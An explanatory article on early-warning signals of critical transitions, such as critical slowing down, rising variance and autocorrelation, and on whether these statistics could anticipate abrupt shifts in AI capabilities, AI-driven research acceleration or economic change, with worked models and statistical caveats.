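# Early-warning signals of critical transitions applied to AI progress

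## Tipping points and three kinds of sudden change in AI

A critical transition is an abrupt shift to a different state that happens when a system's current state stops being stable. For example, a clear lake can turn murky, and dry grassland can become desert. About 34 million years ago, the Earth left a long tropical period and ice spread over Antarctica. Ecologists, climate scientists and economists look for statistical signs that come before such shifts, which they call early-warning signals. The main ones are slower recovery from disturbances and larger, slower fluctuations.

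Many measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do have risen fairly smoothly for years at a time, and people who study the field disagree about whether this will continue. The early-warning signals that researchers use for lakes and ice sheets might also warn that steady AI progress is about to turn abrupt, but only if some part of AI development behaves like those systems.

### The lake

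Most shallow lakes are probably naturally clear, with plenty of underwater plants. When human activity adds nutrients, the water often stays almost as clear as before for a long time, until the nutrients pass a critical level and the lake turns turbid with algae and loses most of its plants (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001, *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*).

The plants account for both the delay and the suddenness. They take nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment down and shelter the water fleas that graze on algae. This keeps the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. Once the plants have gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the mud while feeding, which keeps the water cloudy. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater plants this way in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They came back only when phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which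 they had collapsed, a lag that ecologists call hysteresis.

The lake illustrates the field's vocabulary. The amount of algae is the *state variable*, the quantity that can change suddenly. The nutrient inflow is the *control parameter*, a slowly changing condition that can push the lake to a tipping point. Clear water is a *stable state*, because the lake returns to it after a small *disturbance* such as a storm. The tipping point is a *fold*, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish.

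The lake's condition is like a ball resting in a valley. A storm knocks the ball up one side, and it rolls back. Nutrients make the valley itself shallower and narrower as they build up. The ball stays near the bottom, so anyone who records only its position sees little change. But it rolls back more slowly after each knock, and a smaller knock can carry it over the ridge into the next valley. At the fold, the ridge and the valley floor merge, and the ball rolls away without a knock.

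Scheffer and colleagues also give a minimal model:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the nutrient held in algae, a is the inflow, b is the rate at which nutrients leave the water, and r is how strongly the lake recycles nutrients internally. The function f is near zero when x is well below h and rises towards one as x passes h, more steeply for larger p. Without recycling (r = 0), the lake has one stable state, x = a/b, and the algae increase in proportion to the inflow. The lake can have two stable states at the same inflow only if the slope of r·f(x) exceeds b at some x.

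With b, r and h equal to 1 and p equal to 8, x rises gradually to about 0.77 as the inflow slowly increases from zero. When the inflow passes 0.66, x jumps to about 1.64. The lake becomes clear again only when the inflow falls to 0.39.

Deeper lakes may respond smoothly instead of shifting suddenly. Capon (2015) reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems whose titles or keywords used terms for sudden or non-linear change. Even in that favourable sample, it found little evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, apart from some reports from shallow temperate lakes. So although shallow lakes illustrate a fold well, they are a poor guide to how often folds occur.

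### Where the idea of a warning came from

The idea that ecosystems can change suddenly is older than the search for warnings. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological theory, traces it to work by Lewontin in 1969, Holling in 1973 and May in 1977. In 1984, Wissel described how recovery slows near a threshold. Yet the 2001 lake paper described catastrophic shifts as typically unannounced and warnings as difficult to obtain.

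Studies of climate and ecology between 2003 and 2006 showed how researchers could look for slow recovery in data. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought the results together in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, published in *Nature* in 2009. They argued that although a system's state may change little before a tipping point, its fluctuations should change. They expected this change to be much the same in a fish stock, a brain or an ocean current, because it comes from the mathematics of the tipping point and hardly at all from what the system is made of. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found 887 publications on the subject from 2004 to early 2023, compared with 11 from the previous four decades.

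That generality makes the method appealing for AI, but according to the 2009 review, the signals help where there is already some reason to suspect that a critical transition is possible.

### Three changes that share a name

Developers build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, through *training runs*, in which computers adjust a model's numerical settings to fit a large body of data. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so researchers can compare runs that differ only in their seed. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better.

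A "sudden change in AI" may mean an ability that appears abruptly in a model, research that accelerates once AI does it, or an economy or set of institutions that shifts into a different state. Different things might correspond to the parts of the lake in each case.

| Change | State variable | Candidate control parameter | Possible disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lake turns turbid | Algae in the water | Nutrient inflow | A storm |
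| An ability appears in a model | Score on unseen examples of a task | Amount of training, or model size | An odd batch of training data |
| AI research accelerates | Growth rate of AI capability | Share of research that AI does | A shortage of chips |
| An economy or its institutions shift | Share of work that firms give to AI, or how well an institution functions | Capability and cost of AI, or accumulated damage from its use | A recession or a large outage |

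**Abilities.** A model may go from failing at a task to succeeding at it within a single training run, where researchers can record the score at every step and repeat the run with other seeds. The jump may also come between successive releases, where they have only a handful of data points. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described a jump between releases, calling two coding models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, an inflection point. He wrote that the models had become only incrementally better, but that the gain tipped them "across an invisible capability line" and brought many harder coding problems within reach. On his account, the models improved gradually while their usefulness jumped, so anyone looking for a tipping point would have to decide which of the two to plot.

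The concern in **research** is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. People inside the AI companies share this concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, holds that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

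The state variable for research has to be the growth rate of capability, because the level has been rising all along and has no stable value to return to. The growth rate might have one. If a chip shortage slowed progress for some months and progress then returned to its old pace, that pace would be behaving like a stable state. Rapid growth alone does not mean that a stable state has vanished. The French AI safety centre CeSIA describes a "fast continuous takeoff", in which the growth rate keeps increasing without any jump.

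**Economy and institutions.** The closest match to the lake in writing about AI risk is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a catastrophe that arrives as one decisive event with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption wear down society's resilience until a modest trigger causes a collapse. This loss of resilience corresponds to the shallowing valley, and Kasirzadeh cites the 2009 *Nature* review for the idea of a critical threshold. However, the case rests on a thought experiment set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds would lie. Nobody has yet measured such a loss of resilience in the economy or institutions. A shift of state also need not be a disaster, since firms could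 all reorganise around AI within a few years and prosper. Those who see AI as a normal technology doubt that change will come so quickly.

These changes can happen separately. A model could suddenly gain an ability without speeding up research, and research could accelerate while most firms carried on as before. Signs that a network's test score is about to jump are therefore not signs that the economy is about to do the same. The changes also differ in how much researchers can learn from repeated cases. Scheffer and colleagues point out that where transitions recur, as they do in lakes, researchers may find the thresholds by observation, while the climate is a single case with few transitions to learn from. Small training runs are like lakes in this respect, because a laboratory can do hundreds of them. The worldwide AI research effort and the world economy are more like the climate.

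### The case for thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, they answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

The first example is nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. Adding uranium raises this average smoothly past one, which changes the outcome completely even though each neutron behaves as it did before.

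Their second example is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. It grew gradually, and at some point humans became able to reach the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which change mattered, and this is central to their case. Because nobody understands what carried humans over the threshold, nobody can look at a current AI and tell how close it is to a similar threshold. The missing piece might be long-term memory, continuous learning, or the ability of AIs to build smarter AIs. Crossing the threshold might also take a new architecture and another decade of research.

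Their main argument requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They say thresholds matter for urgency, because a society that waits for obvious danger may have little time left to respond.

The fission example also illustrates a possible warning sign. Suppose a burst of neutrons is injected into a pile that is still below the threshold. If each neutron produces 0.5 new neutrons on average, the burst shrinks to a thousandth of its size in ten generations. At 0.99, this takes nearly 700 generations. Recovery slows as the pile nears the threshold, so a physicist who kept testing it with small bursts could tell that the threshold was approaching.

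The brain example offers no such test, because it is a single case and no one was there to take measurements. The comparison of sizes is also hard to apply. To show how quickly AI can grow by a factor of three or four, Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's models went from 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable settings) in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate. On those figures, AI had already grown by that factor five or six times by GPT-4 without far surpassing humans. This suggests that size alone is the wrong control parameter, though it does not refute their argument, since the threshold could lie at a larger size.

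### What a smooth trend leaves open

People usually respond to the threshold view by pointing to curves of AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the best-known one, from the evaluation organisation METR, which shows that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially.

The lake model shows why such a curve cannot settle the matter. Suppose an observer records the lake only while the inflow rises from zero to 0.5. By the end of the record, x is 0.504 in the version with internal recycling and 0.500 in the version without it. Any ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, and both records would support the same straight-line forecast. Yet if the inflow keeps rising, the lake with recycling flips at an inflow of 0.66, while the other continues to respond smoothly. The curve tracks the ball's average position in its valley. Predicting whether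 that valley is about to disappear requires evidence about the mechanism or about how the ball responds to knocks, and the curve contains little of either.

A long smooth record makes a threshold unlikely within the range of conditions it covers, and a wider range is stronger evidence that the mechanism is gradual. The record is much weaker evidence about conditions that have no precedent, such as AI doing most of the research.

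Whether a gain in capability is visible also depends on which curve is tracked. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure.

Several of the steady trends have already sped up. METR first estimated that the length of task that models can complete doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The sharpest change is in the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which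 fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

That last bend could mean that the research feedback loop has taken hold, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. gw treats this as the default explanation without claiming that it is definitely what happened. If gw is right, the slope changed sevenfold without any stable state disappearing. Under either explanation, the bend became visible only after several models were already past it, too late for a warning.

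## How the warning signals arise and how they are computed

Researchers can't run controlled tests on an ocean current or a national economy, so they usually rely on the small random disturbances that happen anyway. This works because a system's response to a single disturbance and its fluctuations under constant disturbances both depend on its *recovery rate*.

### One disturbance

Suppose that dx/dt = f(x) describes how the state variable x changes while the control parameter stays fixed. At a stable state x*, f(x*) = 0, so x stays where it is. Let y = x − x* be the deviation after a small disturbance. Close to x*, the curve f is almost a straight line, which gives

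dy/dt = −ky

where k, the recovery rate, is the slope of f at x* with its sign reversed. The deviation shrinks as y(t) = y(0)·exp(−kt), and after a time of 1/k about 37% of it is left. In the picture of a ball in a valley, k is the curvature of the valley floor, as Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*.

The simplest equation with a fold is

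dx/dt = m − x²

where the control parameter m falls slowly towards zero. While m is positive, the right-hand side is zero at two places, x = √m and x = −√m. The slope of m − x² is −2x. At x = √m the slope is −2√m, so deviations shrink and the state is stable, with k = 2√m. At x = −√m the slope is +2√m, so deviations grow, and this is the ridge beside the valley. As m falls, the two points approach each other, and k falls with the distance between them. At m = 0 they meet and k is zero. Below that, the equation has no stable state and x runs away.

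This equation can stand in for a lake or an ice sheet because any smooth curve is close to a parabola near two zeros that are about to merge, and a change of units turns that parabola into m − x². Researchers call the fall of k towards zero *critical slowing down*.

Because of the square root, the warning comes late. For k to halve, m has to fall by three quarters, so the system covers most of the distance to the fold before its recovery takes twice as long. In the lake model described earlier, with the same settings, k is 1 when there is no inflow, 0.93 at an inflow of 0.5, 0.72 at 0.6, 0.35 at 0.65, and zero at the fold, at 0.66. More than 70% of the fall in k happens in the last tenth of the rise in inflow.

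### A stream of small disturbances

Real systems never sit still, and the usual way to describe this is to add random pushes, or *noise*, to the recovery equation:

dy = −ky dt + s dW

Here dW is a random push during the short time dt, with mean zero and variance dt, and is independent of earlier pushes. The number s sets the strength of the noise. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026) also start from this equation in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*. Both of the main signals follow from it.

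The first is *variance*, the average squared deviation. Recovery shrinks y at the rate k, so it shrinks the variance v at the rate 2k, while the pushes add s² per unit of time. Hence dv/dt = −2kv + s², and the two effects balance when

v = s²/(2k)

The second is *autocorrelation*, the correlation between the series and itself a time D later. Pushes that arrive after the first measurement are as likely to go up as down, so on average the later deviation is the earlier one multiplied by exp(−kD). As the variance is the same at both times, that factor is also the correlation:

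autocorrelation at interval D = exp(−kD)

The *lag-1 autocorrelation* is the correlation between each measurement and the next. It is high when a system recovers slowly, because the system is still near its previous value at the next measurement.

With s = D = 1, the approach to the fold looks like this:

| Control parameter m | Recovery rate k | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
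|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1/64 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | never | no limit | 1 |

The formulas hold only while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the ridge, 2√m. With s = 1 the fluctuations are too large, and a real system would cross the ridge long before m reached 1/64. With s = 0.03 every variance in the table is about 1,100 times smaller, but the proportions are the same. The fluctuations at m = 1/64 then have a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with a distance of 0.25. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) describes the observer's position as a "race against the clock", because the wait for a random jump over the ridge gets shorter as the fold approaches, but the observer still needs a long record from before the jump.

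In these formulas, noise strength affects the variance but not the autocorrelation. If s doubles while k stays at 1, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2, as it does in the table, but the autocorrelation stays at 0.37. The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues gives this as the reason researchers often report the two together.

### Lopsided fluctuations, flickering and differences across space

The straight-line approximation drops the squared term from the full fold equation, dy/dt = −2√m·y − y². That term makes recovery slower on the side nearer the ridge. At m = 0.25, a deviation of 0.1 towards the ridge starts to recover at a rate of 0.09, and an equal deviation away from it at 0.11. At m = 1/64, the rates are 0.015 and 0.035. Deviations towards the ridge therefore last longer, and the distribution of measurements develops a longer tail on that side. *Skewness* measures this lopsidedness. It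 rises if the other state lies above the current one and falls if it lies below.

Flickering requires two stable states at once and noise strong enough to move the system back and forth between them, whereas critical slowing down concerns small deviations around one stable state. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated both with one model, in which plants or other living resources grow while grazing slowly increases. With weak noise, the resource fluctuated around a single state and then collapsed once. When noise was five times as strong and grazing increased one-tenth as fast, the resource began switching temporarily to the collapsed state after about 2,000 of 10,000 steps. It stayed there for increasingly long periods until it hardly ever returned.

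The statistics differ between the two cases. In the flickering series, the autocorrelation was close to one throughout and rose only weakly, so it gave little information. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose until about step 8,000 and then fell. Jumps to the other state contribute p(1 − p)L² to the variance, where p is the fraction of time the system spends in that state and L is the distance between the two states. This contribution is largest when p is one half, so it shrinks once the system spends most of its time in the other state. Anyone who expects variance to keep rising until the transition would mistake the later fall for a sign that the risk is receding.

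More reliable signs of flickering are a histogram with two peaks, or a two-regime model that fits the data better than a one-regime model, though a seasonal cycle can also produce two peaks. Strictly, neither sign is an early warning, because a flickering system has already changed state several times.

When a system consists of many similar patches, an observer can compare them at one moment instead of following one of them for years. If the patches do not affect each other, the variance across them is again s²/(2k), and a single snapshot is enough to estimate it. If neighbouring patches influence each other, they move together over a distance that grows as k falls. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) found in simulations for *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals* that the spatial signals became useless when this distance was about as large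 as the whole region. They expect the approach to suit forests, where distant trees have little effect on each other, better than ocean currents. Training runs of an AI model that differ only in their random seed would be patches that do not affect each other.

### From a record to a signal

Most researchers have one record of one system. The 2012 guide by Dakos and colleagues sets out a procedure for this case, which many later studies follow with small changes:

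1. Keep only the part of the record before the suspected transition, and make the spacing of the measurements even. Filling gaps by interpolation needs care, because it can create correlation that was not in the data.
2. Remove the trend. The usual method is to smooth the series with a weighted moving average and keep the *residuals*, the differences between the data and the smooth curve.
3. Choose a window, often half the length of the record. Compute the variance, lag-1 autocorrelation and skewness of the residuals inside it, then slide the window forward one measurement and compute them again.
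4. Measure whether each indicator tends to rise, and repeat the calculation with other window lengths and amounts of smoothing.
5. Find out how often a trend as strong would appear by chance.

The usual measure in the fourth step is *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of all pairs of values in the indicator series in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the values 0.37, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A series that always rises has τ = 1, and one with no trend has a τ near zero.

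Finally, Dakos and colleagues fitted the residuals with a simple statistical model that has memory but does not change over time. They used it to generate 1,000 artificial records, called *surrogates*, and ran the same calculation on each. The trend in the real record counts as evidence only if few surrogates show one as strong.

In the simulated collapse, grazing passed the fold at about step 956 of 1,000, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. Autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.94, and at most one in a thousand surrogate series showed a trend that strong. The p-value was 0.07 for the trend in standard deviation and 0.8 for the trend in skewness. So even in a simulation designed to approach a fold slowly, with 970 evenly spaced measurements, only one of the three indicators passed the usual 0.05 threshold at the chosen settings.

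The surrogates are necessary because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. One unusual stretch stays in the window for a long time, and the indicator drifts up or down as it enters and leaves. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, demonstrated this with 400 simulated records of the same grazing model. They kept the grazing rate fixed, so the model was not approaching a tipping point. When each window covered half of the record, τ still took a wide range of positive and negative values. A τ high enough to be in the top tenth with windows covering 5% of the record was only at the 60th percentile with windows covering half of it.

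With those half-length windows, each record gave 61 values of the indicator. These values are far from independent, but the textbook formula for the variance of τ, 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)), assumes that they are. It gives a standard deviation of 0.09, so a τ of 0.3 would look decisive even if the trend arose by chance. Chen and colleagues recommend a corrected version that accounts for the correlation between successive values and needs no surrogates. Readers can conclude very little from a τ reported without its window length and a significance test.

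### What the record has to be like

The derivation and the procedure both make demands on the data:

- The series has to fluctuate around a stable state, and that state has to move slowly compared with the speed of recovery.
- Measurements have to come more often than the system recovers.
- The noise has to keep roughly the same strength and character throughout.
- Each window has to contain enough measurements to give a usable estimate.

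Clarke and colleagues quantified the first of these. They simulated thousands of records approaching a fold and thousands of controls, and varied the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change. Signals computed over time distinguished the two groups only when this ratio was below about 0.1, even with the best possible window length. With a poor window length, the limit could fall below 0.01. Spatial signals remained somewhat useful up to a ratio of about 1, provided that the patches were only weakly connected.

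In many of the systems that people most want warnings about, conditions change too fast for the signals to be reliable. Assuming that the climate changes substantially over 50 years, Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate the ratio of a system's response time to that period as 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. When conditions change this fast, the system never settles near its stable state, and its fluctuations depend as much on its past state as on its current one. A fast enough change can even cause a transition by itself.

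The second requirement follows from the formula for the autocorrelation, exp(−kD). With k = 1 and one measurement every five units of time, the autocorrelation is 0.007. When k has halved, it is still only 0.08, which is hard to tell from zero. Many monitoring programmes make this worse by deliberately spacing out their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which is a nuisance in most other kinds of statistics.

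Seasonal systems also break the first requirement, because the state they return to rises and falls every year. Suerhoff and colleagues studied an extreme case, a simulated system that a slow cycle pushes from one state to the other and back. They wanted to predict when it would stop jumping between states. Variance and autocorrelation, computed for each cycle, gave some warning, but the timing of the jump within each cycle gave more.

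### Two ways to get a false trend

A trend left in the data can raise both variance and lag-1 autocorrelation without any loss of stability. If measurements with no memory and a variance of 1 scatter around a line that rises by 3.5 units across the window, the line adds a variance of about 1 (3.5 squared, divided by 12). The window then has a variance of about 2 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.5, though the noise itself has no autocorrelation. If the underlying curve is flat in the early windows and steep in the late ones, both indicators rise steadily. Several measures of AI capability have steepened in this way, so an analyst who skipped the second step of the procedure, removing the trend, or did it badly would easily find false warning signals in them.

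Subtracting a smooth curve that follows the data too closely can also remove the slow fluctuations that carry the signal, leaving only the fast ones. In the simulated collapse, Dakos and colleagues found that the narrowest smoothing turned the trend in standard deviation negative, even though the resource was approaching a fold. They therefore advise repeating the analysis with many settings. No setting is right for every record, because the choice depends on how fast the system recovers, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

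**Changing noise.** In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a process that has no tipping point and whose variance grows linearly. Over 100 runs, the average τ between the variance and the control parameter was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a system approaching a fold, so τ alone would have given a stronger warning for the process with no tipping point.

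Comparing variance with autocorrelation catches this example, but not every change in the noise. The pushes can also have memory, as when a run of dry years affects a forest. With k fixed at 1 and measurements one unit of time apart, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for this case gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.60 if the memory of the noise fades at a rate of 2, and 0.85 if it fades at a rate of 0.5. A change in the weather would then look like a system losing stability.

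A new instrument can have a similar effect, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. If the true variance is 0.5 and the true autocorrelation is 0.37, as in the first row of the table, and the measurement error also has a variance of 0.5, the record shows a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.18. Replacing the instrument with a perfect one doubles the measured autocorrelation but halves the measured variance. This disagreement between the two signals suggests that something other than slowing is responsible.

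The best protection is to measure recovery directly, by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return, because the return time depends on k and hardly at all on the strength of the background noise. If that is impossible, an analyst can compare the variance with an independent record of the disturbances, such as rainfall. Brock and Carpenter (2012), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, instead estimate the pull towards the stable state and the random pushes separately from the same data. In their simulations, this helped to tell a loss of stability from a change in the noise, but the estimates became very uncertain close to the transition.

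### How many measurements it takes

An autocorrelation estimated from n measurements has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the true value. Suppose that a is 0.5 in an early window and 0.7 in a late one, and that the windows do not overlap. The squared standard errors are 0.75/n and 0.51/n, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.26/n). For the difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors,

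n = 4 × 1.26 / 0.2² = 126

Each of the two windows therefore needs at least about 126 measurements. With that many, random error would still push the estimated difference below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the change four times out of five takes about 250 measurements per window.

A rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 is a substantial change. With D = 1, it means that k has fallen from 0.69 to 0.36, and by the square-root rule the system has covered nearly three quarters of the distance to the fold. Smaller changes take far more data to detect. At an inflow of 0.5, k is 0.93 in the lake model with internal recycling and 1 in the version without it. Telling the two apart by autocorrelation, with one measurement per unit of time, would take about 11,000 measurements of each. The fluctuations contain the information that the smooth curve lacks, but hardly anyone could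 extract it at that distance from the fold.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 measurements per window. With 40, the autocorrelation in this example would have to rise by about 0.35 to be detectable. Some studies have had far fewer measurements. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* used samples taken every three days, so a 30-day window held only ten observations. The indicators in those windows often fell when, in theory, they should have risen, and the paper describes these results as possibly unreliable.

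Chen and colleagues tested how having fewer measurements affects the signal. They simulated records of 20,000 measurements in which the grazing rate rose towards the fold, then kept only some of the measurements and removed the trend. With 2,000 or more, τ was usually positive, as it should be. With 200 or fewer, its values were spread almost evenly around zero, as they would be for random data. The signal was already faint because the grazing rate stopped at 1.1, well short of the fold at 2.6, but an early warning has to be detectable while the system is still some distance from the fold.

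Measuring more often helps only up to a point. Once measurements are much closer together than the recovery time, each one mostly repeats the last. The standard error of k is then about √(2k/T), where T is the length of the record, and no longer depends on the number of measurements. To estimate k to within a quarter of its value, the record has to cover about 32 recovery times (32/k), and the recovery rate has to stay roughly constant throughout. For a system that takes a month to recover, each window has to be close to three years long. As k falls, the same relative precision requires a longer record, while less time remains before the transition.

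### Newer methods

Masuda's method uses only the variance, and tests how it rises rather than just whether it rises. Since v = s²/(2k) and k = 2√m, the variance near a fold grows as one over the square root of the remaining distance m, so it rises more and more steeply as the system approaches the fold. The method takes the variance at successive values of the control parameter u and fits both a straight line and the curve a·(c − u)^(−γ) + b, which goes to infinity at u = c. When the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and forecasts a tipping point at c.

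In seven simulated set-ups with a tipping point, the method raised an alarm in 93% to 100% of runs. It raised no alarms in 200 runs without a tipping point, half of which used the growing-noise process that had produced false alarms with Kendall's τ. That process is a fairly easy test because its variance grows linearly, which is the exact alternative the method considers. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate would be harder to distinguish from a fold.

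The forecasts of where the tipping point lies were much weaker. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of them were off by no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting point to the tipping point. The earliest alarms tended to put the tipping point too close. Masuda used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter. Several comparable methods used more, between 250 and 2,000 at each value, but few real records have even as many as Masuda used. Masuda did not apply the method to any real records.

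Other researchers train a neural network instead of choosing an indicator themselves. They simulate many series and train the network to distinguish those that approach a tipping point from those that do not. It can then detect combinations of features that no single indicator captures. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, one such network did better than the traditional indicators on complex simulated data and on some real records. However, its training examples come from equations that someone chose. Data from a lake may well resemble those examples, but it is much less clear that a series of AI benchmark scores would. If the examples are wrong for the data, the network's output does not show it.

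More elaborate statistics cannot make up for measuring the wrong quantity. Near a fold, a system with many interacting parts becomes less stable in only one direction, meaning one combination of its variables, and may remain just as stable in every other. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that when the measured quantity mixes the weakening direction with a stable one, its variance is the sum of the two contributions, and only one of them grows.

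With the numbers in the table, an observer who measures only the weakening direction and sets an alarm for a 50% rise in variance gets the alarm when the variance reaches 0.75, after the system has covered 56% of the distance to the fold. If the measurement also includes a stable part with a constant variance of 10, the total starts at 10.5 and reaches the threshold of 15.75 only after 99% of the distance. Between m = 0.25 and m = 1/64, the variance in the weakening direction quadruples from 1 to 4, but the measured variance rises by only about 27%, from 11 to 14.

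An observer who doesn't know about the stable part will also think the fold is further away than it is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the lack of a clear signal is not evidence of safety. An index that averages dozens of AI benchmarks is such a mixture, so it could hide slowing in any one of them.

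## Sudden changes without a signal, and signals without a sudden change

The signals described so far depend on one sequence of events: conditions change slowly, the valley flattens, recovery slows, and then the stable state disappears. Some abrupt changes happen in other ways, and sometimes recovery slows but no abrupt change follows.

In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues sorted abrupt transitions by cause. The fold is a form of *bifurcation-induced tipping*, in which changing conditions destroy a stable state or make it unstable. A *bifurcation* is any point at which a small change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's states. In a *noise-induced transition*, random fluctuations carry the system over the ridge while the valley is still there. In a *rate-induced transition*, conditions change faster than the system can follow.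 Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add a fourth cause, a single large shock, such as a megafire that destroys a forest. Real transitions can combine several of these causes.

### Jumps over a ridge that is still there

The average wait for a noise-induced jump depends exponentially on the height of the ridge and the strength of the noise. For the fold equation used earlier, dx/dt = m − x² with noise of strength s, the standard approximation is

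average wait = (π/√m) · exp(8m^(3/2) / 3s²)

At m = 0.25, the recovery rate k is 1. Raising the noise s from 0.2 to 0.3 shortens the average wait for a jump from about 26,000 time units to about 255. The variance rises from 0.02 to 0.045, while the recovery rate and the autocorrelation stay the same. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes classify a rise in variance caused by growing noise as a false positive. The rise is a false alarm about a fold, but an observer would be wrong to ignore it in this example, because a jump has become a hundred times more likely.

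Even when a system really is approaching a fold, noise can make it jump early. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, stress that recovery and the risk of escape change at different speeds: near a fold, k falls with the square root of the remaining distance, but the height of the ridge falls with the 3/2 power of that distance. Suppose s stays at 0.2 while m falls from 0.25 to 0.14. The recovery rate k falls by only a quarter, to 0.75, but the average wait before a jump falls from 26,000 time units to about 280. Detecting that fall in k at two standard errors would take two windows of about 220 time units each, so the jump could easily come before an observer had enough data.

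When noise is strong enough to push a system from one state to another, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, propose looking for flickering between the states instead of slower recovery from disturbances. This helps only if the system enters the other state and returns before settling there. Some researchers describe grokking, in which a neural network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after memorising its training examples, as a noise-driven escape of this kind. A single large shock gives even less warning, because the system's behaviour need not change before the shock arrives.

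### Conditions that change too fast

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate a rate-induced transition with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where the control parameter λ rises at a steady speed v. If λ stops at any value, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and recovers at the rate 2√μ. With μ = 0.25 that rate is always 1, so an analyst who tested the system under fixed conditions would never find any slowing.

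While λ rises, though, the stable state keeps moving and the system trails it by a distance d. The pull back towards the stable state is d − d², which peaks at 0.25 when d = 0.5. If the stable state moves faster than 0.25, the pull cannot keep up and x runs away. The ridge is at d = 1, so an analyst who assumed that the pull kept growing all the way to the ridge would put the maximum safe speed at 1, four times too high.

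Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes write that no slowing comes before rate-induced transitions. This is true of recovery under fixed conditions, but recovery can slow while conditions are changing. When the system trails by a distance d, small disturbances around its trailing position die out at the rate 1 − 2d, which falls from 0.45 at a speed of 0.2 to zero at 0.25. Ashwin and colleagues point out that steady drift turns the problem into an ordinary fold in which the speed is the control parameter. The usual signals can therefore appear if the speed rises slowly, but an abrupt acceleration leaves no time for them to develop.

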